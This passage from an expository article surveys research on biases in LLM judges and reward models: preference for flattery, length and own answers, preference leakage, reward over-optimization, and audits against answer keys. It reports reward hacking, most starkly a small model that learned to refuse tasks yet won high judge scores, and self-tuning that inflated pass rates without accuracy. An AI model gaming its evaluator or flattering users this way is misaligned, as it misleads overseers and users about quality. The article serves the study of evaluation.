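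The team used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. A sycophantic answer requires an opinion to agree with, so the team generated questions such as whether modern art isn't just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a specific answer is plainly better. Three people compared each pair of answers, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. Paid online workers judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves, which is a weakness because they knew what they were looking for.

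They tested three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The reward models are relevant because some of the tuning studies used similar models, such as ArmoRM, to choose training pairs. The table gives the average for the four reward models.

| Feature added | Reward models chose this version | People chose this version |
|---|---|---|
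| Length | 60% | 34% |
| Structure | 90% | about as often |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |
| Vagueness | 61% | much less often |

The AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about 50 percent of the time. With 100 pairs, the standard error of such a percentage is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points or more. The AI judges also disagreed strongly with people about length and vagueness.

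People seem to have had no common view on flattery, unlike the AI judges, which showed a clear preference. The even split among people therefore doesn't mean that flattery improved half of the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the three annotators by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Random votes would average 75 percent on this measure, or a little less if some of them were "tie". Agreement averaged 74 percent on the sycophancy pairs, 72 percent on the length pairs and 86 percent on the vagueness pairs.

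This also makes it hard to interpret, for these two features, the paper's other measure, which is the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the human majority. The reward models picked the flattering version nearly as often as people did but disagreed with the majority on about 41 percent of pairs. If the majority is close to random, no judge could do much better.

The reward models were almost neutral on jargon, preferring it 48 percent of the time, and they differed from people because people disliked it. Yet in a sample of the models' training data, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators had preferred that answer 54 percent of the time. The difference may arise because technical terms in ordinary answers come with expertise, whereas the rewrites added only the terms. The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer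 had extra jargon or vagueness. This cut the models' preference for jargon by 26 points and for vagueness by 30, and barely changed their scores on a general test of reward models, so these preferences depend on the training data and developers can change them.

Quality was not fixed for every feature. The vague answers are worse by design, so preferring them is a mistake. The paper's example of a lengthened answer also adds some content, including advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. A judge could reasonably give credit for that, although people chose the longer version only a third of the time.

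### Notes attached to an unchanged answer

Another way to hold quality fixed is to attach a note to an unchanged answer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, did this for four of the seven cues they studied, using 4,500 questions and seven judges that scored answers from 1 to 10. A note that 87 percent of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave by about 1.6 points on average. A note that 92 percent had found the answer helpful also lowered them, by about half a point. A statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised them by about 0.8.

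Across all seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.9 points, while favourable ones raised them by at most about 0.2. The study has no human scores for comparison, and an unsure grader may have good reason to consider other reviewers' opinions. But considering those opinions cannot explain why praise from reviewers lowered the score.

### When a judge favours its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) links it to probability, in that AI judges tend to give higher scores to text that resembles what they would have written.

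A judge that favours its own answers may be right. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B compare its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3 percent of the time, while Llama, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, more often than Qwen did, so the gap between Qwen and Llama may not reflect favouritism by Qwen. In a separate check, the panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

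The researchers therefore measure bias as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the panel's. If δ is the true quality advantage of the judge's answer on a prompt and b is the undeserved credit the judge gives itself, then

$$\text{bias score} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta)\big]$$

where σ is the same function as before and the averages run over prompts. For Qwen2.5-72B the score is 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2 points, so if anything it was too modest.

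Tasks with known answers don't need the panel. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on mathematics, factual questions and coding. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately and favoured their own answers more. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97 percent of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86 percent of the time.

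That second figure may have little to do with authorship, because a model that made a mistake in a calculation may accept the same mistake in any answer it judges. A weak judge can also get a high bias score by choosing at random. In *Beyond the Surface*, the bias score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, but this doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are fairer. If the smallest model chooses at random, it gives its own answers a win rate of 50 percent. If the panel gives those poor answers 8 percent, the bias score is 42 points without any self-preference.

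### A control for bad judging

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and found other models whose answers were also worse than that reference. They then measured

$$\text{self-preference} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[s(\text{own answer}) - s(\text{other model's answer})\big]$$

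where s is the probability that the judge votes for the inferior answer over the reference. Random voting and shared mistakes raise both terms, so they largely cancel.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval prompts, using the answers and panel verdicts that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released.

| Judge | Vote for own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
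|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The control reverses the trend. The smallest models voted for their own bad answers about half the time because they could barely judge. Larger models seldom made this error, but authorship accounted for a larger share of the errors they did make.

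Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some sizeable effects remained. On factual multiple-choice questions, for example, Llama-3.3-70B was still 23 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's. The matching is imperfect, since two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad, but stricter matching gave similar results.

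Human ratings offer another way to hold quality constant. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models, had the same nine models rate them too, and fitted a regression:

$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_{F}\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

S is the average human score, α is a constant, η_d adjusts for the aspect being rated, and ε is error. δ_j and β_j allow for judges that are more lenient or less sensitive to quality than people. That leaves γ_j as the bonus for the judge's own answers and λ_F as the bonus for other models from the same company. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-preference, Llama 3 8B had negative self-preference, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured their own families. These effects were small, around 0.02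 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but about as large as the difference between the two leading models.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, report much larger effects. They used pairs of answers to which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given nearly equal scores. For each of 20 judges, they measured how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in pairs written by other models. The resulting bias ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, which chose its own answer in 74 percent of pairs against a baseline of 43 percent. Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured those of other models.

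The baseline probably does not remove general preferences for length or style, although the paper presents it as doing so. As defined, it includes each pair of answers by other models twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This corrects for judges that are swayed by position, but a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The +0.31 may therefore combine self-preference with a general preference for length or style, which could explain why it is so much larger than the estimates from the other studies.

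A small tuned model is not the judge, so its benchmark score cannot gain from pure self-preference, but it can gain if the judge favors features that the model's answers share with the judge's own.

### Stronger judges are steadier, but not neutral

Stronger judges are harder to sway with crude cues. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, unfavourable cues lowered an answer's score by 0.36 points when GPT-4.1 was the judge and by 0.85 to 0.94 points with three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers see no clear link between a judge's size and its susceptibility, and seven judges are too few to settle the question.

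Changing only the scoring instructions can also change an answer's score. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the possible scores from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 to 5. On one benchmark, this changed 24 percent of GPT-4o's scores and 46 percent of Qwen3-8B's.

Despite these two results, strong judges can still be biased. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all leading models when they showed the large preference for flattery. In the controlled comparison of Qwen models, self-preference increased with model size, and Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's bias and the quality of its own answers. A stronger judge will probably make fewer random errors and be less sensitive to superficial cues, but a developer still has to measure its biases.

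### From rewritten answers to tuned models

In the most extreme demonstration, in 2024, a model that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt reached top scores on three benchmarks with AI judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues cite this result among the reasons for wider audits. Together with the paired experiments, it leaves little doubt that a judge can prefer an answer that is no better. These experiments don't show whether ordinary preference tuning produces such answers.

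Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that AI judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link practically disappeared once the regression included human scores. The models had not been told to pad their answers, and people also rated the longer ones higher. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o was told to lengthen answers and change nothing else, and people mostly rejected the results. Tuning could lengthen a model's answers in either way, so it is uncertain whether higher scores for longer answers are inflated.

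A model's score also depends on how often tuning changes the style of its answers. Suppose a judge picks the flattering version of an answer 80 percent of the time, and tuning only adds flattery to some answers. The tuned model's win rate against its untuned version would rise from 50 to 51.5 percent if tuning added flattery on 5 percent of prompts, and to 65 percent if it did so on half of them. The 80 percent figure comes from the sycophancy experiment and applies only to questions in which the user expresses an opinion. To find out how often tuning adds flattery, researchers have to train a model and examine its answers.

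## Experiments that train small models on a judge's preferences

Researchers can test how a judge's preferences affect a model by training the model on those preferences and having another judge grade the result. OpenAI ran an influential experiment of this kind in 2022, before AI judges were widely used.

### A rising score and falling quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined how the quality of a model's answers changes as the model is trained harder on an imperfect measure of that quality. Asking people to judge the answers after every step would have been expensive, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these to train smaller reward models with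 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a smaller reward model to tune a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, and scored the answers with the gold model.

As tuning went on, the smaller reward model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, but then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

To measure how far tuning had moved the language model, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence from its starting version. This is the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of the change in log-probability that appears as Δ(y) in the DPO loss. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas fit the gold score:

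$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two formulas. RL stands for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling, which Snorkel's AlpacaEval entry used with n = 16, picks one of n answers without changing the language model's parameters. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

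The table works through the best-of-n formula with invented constants, a = 1 and b = 1/3.

| Answers per prompt, n | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.46 |

The answer chosen from 150 is about as good for the user as one chosen from 6, although the smaller reward model scores it higher.

Inflation can start well before the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage where a higher training score goes with lower true quality. Before that stage, quality can still be rising, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues describe the simplest way this can happen. Suppose the training score is true quality plus independent random error, and both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for lucky errors, and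 the real share of any gain is

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the variance of the error is a third of the variance of quality, a quarter of every gain is inflation. Under these assumptions, stronger selection would never lower quality. Quality did fall in the experiment, so simple random error can't be the whole explanation.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons both reduced the problem, but more comparisons may not help in the same way with AI feedback. In the experiment, extra labels brought the reward model closer to the gold model, which was right by definition. Extra labels from GPT-4 bring a model closer to GPT-4's preferences, including its mistaken ones. Using thousands of pairs averages out noise but not consistent bias. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions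 with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as low in noise and high in bias, and human feedback as the opposite.

### The same hump with DPO

DPO can over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They varied β, the setting that controls how close a model stays to its reference copy, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The training preferences came from people, so GPT-4 was a held-out judge.

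Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. At the β setting that allowed the most movement, results were best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst and began to decline almost at once. Its implicit reward also correlated more strongly with answer length than the larger models' did, and the researchers suspect that models with little capacity rely on simple features. Penalizing length during training did not eliminate the decline.

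Zephyr's scores, by contrast, kept improving over three full passes. GPT-4 was the judge in both cases, but it had also supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr, and a judge is unlikely to give a model lower scores for moving closer to the judge's own preferences. That could explain the difference, but so could the task, the choice of β or the preference data. Nobody has published a comparison that would show which explanation is right.

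### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on answers the judge wrote. The researchers drew 30,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer all of them. They then trained three copies of Mistral-7B by supervised fine-tuning, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. Both student models started from versions without chat tuning, which limited the influence of other models' data. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students against one another on prompts from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

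The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same pair of students. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. An equivalent form of the paper's formula is

$$\text{leakage}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-W(i,j)}{W(i,i)+W(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j)-W(j,i)}{W(j,j)+W(j,i)}\right]$$

The score is positive if each student does better with its own teacher as judge than with the other teacher. The paper works through the two Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval:

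| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

For GPT-4o's student, the fraction is (55.1 − 36.8) / (55.1 + 36.8) = 0.199. For Gemini's student, it is (63.2 − 44.9) / (63.2 + 44.9) = 0.169. The average is 0.184, or 18.4 percent. The two judges evaluated the same answers but picked different models as better.

When win rates are near 50 percent, the leakage score is close to the gap between the two judges in percentage points, here 18.3. It does not measure how much either judge inflates a score. If the fair result were halfway between the two judges' results, each judge would have given its own student about 9 extra points.

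| Pair of teacher-judges | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B: average | Qwen-2.5-14B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 18.4% | 28.7% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 19.8% | 13.1% | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.4% | −1.5% | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores are large whenever Gemini is one of the judges and about zero when it is not. Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions, and concluded that Gemini was the most biased towards its own students, GPT-4o the next most and Llama the least. Two judges can still be biased when the score is zero. If GPT-4o and Llama favoured GPT-4o's style equally, they would agree about the students and the score would not detect the bias.

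In a significance test on the Arena-Hard prompts, all the pairs with Gemini scored clearly above zero. The sizes of the scores are less certain. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7 to 38.7 percent, but the AlpacaEval score changed by only 2 points. The paper also gives two figures for the Llama and Gemini score for Mistral on Arena-Hard, 13.1 percent in the main results and 7.4 percent in the significance test.

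### What passes from teacher to student

The judges did not seem to recognize their students. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o two answers and asked which came from its own student, it was right 52 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and the other two judges did worse. Yet a small text classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82 percent of the time. The students had learned distinctive patterns, and a judge can reward those patterns without identifying their source. This makes leakage harder to spot than self-preference, where one of the answers being compared is the judge's own.

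Some of these habits concern presentation. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove distinctive features while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5 percent to 9.0 with style removed, 9.8 with formatting removed, and 11.2 with characteristic wording removed. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell only from 18.8 percent to about 14.5 with style or formatting removed, and hardly at all with wording removed. The remaining score could come from differences in content that the judges value differently, or from habits that the rewriting didn't remove.

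Leakage was smallest on mathematics and other questions with a definite answer, and larger on writing and programming. It grew steadily with the share of a teacher's answers in the training data, and the researchers found no share low enough to be safe.

A developer can't avoid this leakage just by choosing a newer model from the same company. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average leakage was 8.9 percent, compared with 23.6 percent when the teachers judged their own students. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8 percent. Those judges are less closely related to the teachers, but they are also weaker, and a more erratic judge will show any preference less strongly.

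Smaller students tended to show more leakage:

| Student family | Smallest version | Largest version | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 26.8% (1B) | 23.4% (8B) | 26.8% (1B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.1% (0.5B) | 27.9% (14B) | 35.4% (3B) |
| Qwen 3 | 31.8% (0.6B) | 25.6% (14B) | 31.8% (0.6B) |

Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn surface features that recur throughout the data, which fits the 2024 finding that small models rely more on length. But the trend is modest. The smallest and largest versions differ by 3 to 6 points, less than the change from rewording the judges' instructions on Arena-Hard. Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between training score and gold score in models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Small models may therefore be somewhat more prone to inflation, but the evidence does not support treating it as a problem unique to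 them.

Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which they describe as distilled from OpenAI's GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, than in Chatbot Arena's human voting. This is very weak evidence, because the difference is only four places in total among 41 models, and models without any link to the judge also change places between the two rankings. The researchers call it a case study and say that few developers document which model they used as a teacher.

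A separate test on pairs that people had already judged suggests how the bias might be corrected. GPT-4 made more errors in one direction than the other, by 17.8 percentage points. Warning it against favouritism did not narrow the gap, which was then 18.3 points, but adjusting its verdicts using a second set of human-labelled pairs reduced it to 7.3 points.

### Why leakage was smaller after DPO

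All these scores come from supervised tuning. When Li and colleagues used DPO instead, with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, the average score for Mistral-7B fell from 23.6 to 5.2 percent, and its AlpacaEval score was 2.7 percent. This may seem reassuring, since small chat models usually get their AI feedback through DPO or a related method.

The two methods gave the students very different material. In supervised tuning, each student was trained to reproduce 30,000 complete answers by its teacher, including the phrasing and layout. For DPO, the researchers first tuned Mistral on answers written by people. They then took two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used GPT-4o and Gemini separately to label the better one. The resulting datasets contained the same answers and differed only on the pairs that the two teachers labeled differently. If the labels matched on 80 percent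 of the pairs, four-fifths of the training data was identical for both students, so their similarity is hardly surprising.

The leakage score also leaves out any preference the two teachers share, so the 5.2 percent measures only the part of DPO's effect that depends on which teacher supplied the feedback.

DPO can increase a habit much more than imitation does if the labels consistently favour it. Geng, Ivison and colleagues showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers that differed in their number of sections with bold headings.

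| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 sections in both answers | 6.1 |

No answer in the pairs of 3 and 2 had more than three sections, but the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The pairs set no limit on how far to widen the gap. Real preference data are less consistent, since the longer or tidier answer sometimes loses. Still, the experiment shows that DPO does not inherently keep changes in style small.

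Zephyr's preference data also differed from Li and colleagues' in that GPT-4 had written some of the answers it rated, which could increase leakage. Whenever GPT-4 rated its own answer highest, DPO pushed Zephyr towards GPT-4's writing as well as its preferences.

As a rough calculation, suppose a tuned model would win 20 percent of comparisons under a neutral judge, and a judge's bias towards models it helped train adds a fixed bonus inside σ. The leakage measured on AlpacaEval after supervised tuning would then raise the win rate to about 26.5 percent, and the leakage measured after DPO would raise it to about 21 percent. Meng and colleagues' DPO runs gained roughly 7 to 14 points on AlpacaEval, so this bias is unlikely to explain gains of that size. Preferences common to many judges, such as those for length and structure, could explain more.

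### A weak teacher behind the gain

Another possibility is that AI feedback repairs a defect left by supervised tuning. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that in many recipes the model that writes the example answers (the "teacher") is weaker than the model that supplies the preferences (the "critic"). In Zephyr's recipe, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the dialogues and GPT-4 rated the answers.

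The study used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. One group of models received supervised tuning on all the prompts. Another received supervised tuning on 10 percent of them, which was enough because further examples from the same teacher added little. This second group then received DPO on the other 90 percent, using a critic model's comparisons between one answer from the teacher and one from the student. The study scored the models on the first version of AlpacaEval, always using the critic model as the judge.

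With GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic, AI feedback could raise the win rate by more than 10 points over supervised tuning alone, though Llama 7B gained much less. But supervised tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, adding the preference stage brought little or no improvement, and the same was true when Claude filled both roles. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI feedback came almost entirely from the difference in strength between teacher and critic.

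They illustrate the reason with a simulated choice among 100 actions ranked by quality. A strong teacher's actions centre on the 80th percentile and a weak student's on the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own actions improves the student, but only among actions it already tends to take. Copying the teacher moves it directly to the teacher's better actions.

The base model also mattered more than the source of the preference data. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1 percent after training on preferences between Mistral's answers, and 68.5 percent after training on preferences between Llama 7B's answers. Llama 7B reached 47.6 and 45.0 percent on the same two datasets. Switching datasets changed the win rate by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, while switching base models changed it by 23.5 points.

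These results explain where a gain came from, but they don't establish that it was real. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model and instructions for the critic and the judge, to give AI feedback its best chance. Models trained by either method could therefore have adapted to the judge. The later work on leakage suggests that imitation may have benefited more, because a model that copies GPT-4's answers also copies its style, and GPT-4 then grades the result. Some of imitation's success against AI feedback could therefore be leakage. Testing this would require grading the GPT-4-trained models with Claude and the Claude-trained models with GPT-4.

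Geng and colleagues later showed that preference tuning can help even without a strong model as a teacher. They removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then tuned two Llama models on the rest, either by imitating the preferred answers or with DPO.

| Model and training | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
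| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 62.9 | 18.7 | 57.8 |
| after imitation | 61.8 | 12.3 | 54.0 |
| after DPO | 64.0 | 22.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.8 | 24.9 | 63.9 |
| after imitation | 65.7 | 8.9 | 56.1 |
| after DPO | 72.0 | 26.3 | 64.5 |

Training both models to copy weaker answers made them worse, but training them to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one made them slightly better. GPT-4 still rated the answers to determine which was preferred. In a further experiment, Geng and colleagues used no judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model, assuming that the larger model's were better. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.7 to 84.2 percent and the eight-benchmark average from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the preferences, the average fell to 63.2.

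These are small changes, but the same idea worked in a full training recipe. The open model Tülu 3 was trained on GPT-4o's ratings of answers by strong models, which cost about $10,000 to collect. Geng and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained it to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks that includes knowledge and mathematics tests. GPT-4o supplied no preferences for this training, so the results can't come from learning GPT-4o's preferences. Preference tuning therefore produces some real improvement, and Sharma and colleagues' explanation does not account for all of its gains.

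### Training against judges that reason

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether a stronger training judge would protect against inflation, using a modern version of the 2022 experiment. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The judges then supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning on three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

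Every chat model trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually over-optimized. Most reached the top score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but did not prevent it. Penalizing movement away from the starting model did not prevent it either, and neither did using marking criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt.

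The judges' earlier agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict how highly it would score the models trained against them. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, or 89.7 with the marking criteria, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to models trained against the reasoning judge and not to those trained against the larger non-reasoning judge.

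In at least one case, training against a reasoning judge only appeared to succeed. The researchers read 100 outputs from the Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it consistently declined the tasks. For example, it refused to write a 350-word essay about changing one's habits to become successful. The gold judge gave such outputs high marks, and several rewrites of its instructions did not solve the problem.

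The same model then did well on Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. The table also includes a second Llama model, which was trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. This model also got its scores by exploiting the judges.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
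| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 79.8% | 81.2% |

A small model that declined to write anything scored higher on creative writing than Gemini 2.5. In school-testing terms, this is closer to cheating than to coaching. It is also the clearest case of a benchmark score that is almost unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure.

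Changing the judge, the prompts and the scoring method at the same time did not expose the problem. GPT-4.1 was not a fully held-out judge, because OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b, whose scores the training judge had learned to imitate. A judge from another company might have detected the problem, but the result shows that an audit can miss a lot when it relies on one more language model. Unlike the gold model in the 2022 experiment, which was right by definition, the gold judge here was wrong, and people discovered this only by reading the outputs.

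Ordinary preference tuning is much less likely to go this far. Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours, and gold scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Throughout training, the model could try new kinds of output and be rewarded for whatever worked. Even with this training, the Qwen chat models did not reach Llama's level on Arena-Hard. Zephyr's DPO runs took a few hours and used a fixed set of answers by other models, so the model had no chance to find a trick absent from the data and be rewarded for it. In a model tuned with DPO on a fixed dataset, inflation is more likely to come from exaggerating a habit already present in the preferred answers.

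## Audits against answers that can be checked

A short program can check the answer to a school mathematics problem, whereas a judge's verdict on a travel blog is hard to prove wrong. With mathematics problems, an auditor can therefore keep the same questions and answers and compare the judge's marks with marks from an answer key. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this with a small model that learned from its own verdicts. The experiment is the closest counterpart in AI to a school audit test.

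### A key the judge never sees

Zhou used GSM8K problems and Qwen3-4B, a chat model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. The model wrote four answers to each training question and then judged them without seeing the answer key. Zhou paired answers the model had accepted with answers it had rejected, and tuned the model on these pairs with DPO. For the audit, a program checked the model's final answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems against the key. Zhou calls the key a hidden anchor because it never appeared in a prompt or influenced the training.

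Tuning raised the judge's pass rate from 72 to 94 percent on average over three runs, while accuracy went from 21 to 20 percent. In a smaller audit over five rounds of training, the pass rate stayed near 90 percent and accuracy stayed flat. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were cleanly laid out but had mistakes in the arithmetic. They were shorter after tuning than before, so padding does not explain the gap between pass rate and accuracy.

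### The judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the judge's pass rate minus the share of answers that are correct. Let a be the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (its false-positive rate) and n the share of correct answers that it rejects (its false-negative rate). The judge passes most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

$$p = a(1-n) + (1-a)f$$

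and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$\text{gap} = p - a = (1-a)f - a\,n$$

Wrongly accepted answers widen the gap and wrongly rejected ones narrow it.

Zhou reports the judge's error rates for one of the three runs, the one with the mildest inflation. The judge accepted 65.1 percent of wrong answers before tuning and 90.6 percent afterwards. It accepted about 96 percent of correct answers both times. With accuracy after tuning rounded to 20 percent, 1,000 answers would divide as follows.

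| Per 1,000 answers | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 209 | 200 |
| Correct and accepted | 201 | 193 |
| Wrong | 791 | 800 |
| Wrong and accepted | 515 | 725 |
| Pass rate | 71.6% | 91.8% |
| Judge–truth gap | 50.7 points | 71.8 points |

The judge already scored answers far too high before tuning. Zhou's headline gap of 74 points, averaged over the three runs, includes 51 points that were there before tuning. Only the roughly 23 points that tuning added are score inflation, and none of them reflect real improvement.

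Because a pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the share of answers the model gets right. This bound is arithmetic, so no experiment could break it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It shows how much inflation is possible at a given accuracy. A model that gets 90 percent of its answers right can have a gap of at most 10 points, while one that gets 20 percent right can have a gap of up to 80. After tuning, Qwen3-4B's gap was most of the maximum its accuracy allowed.

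### What other judges made of the same answers

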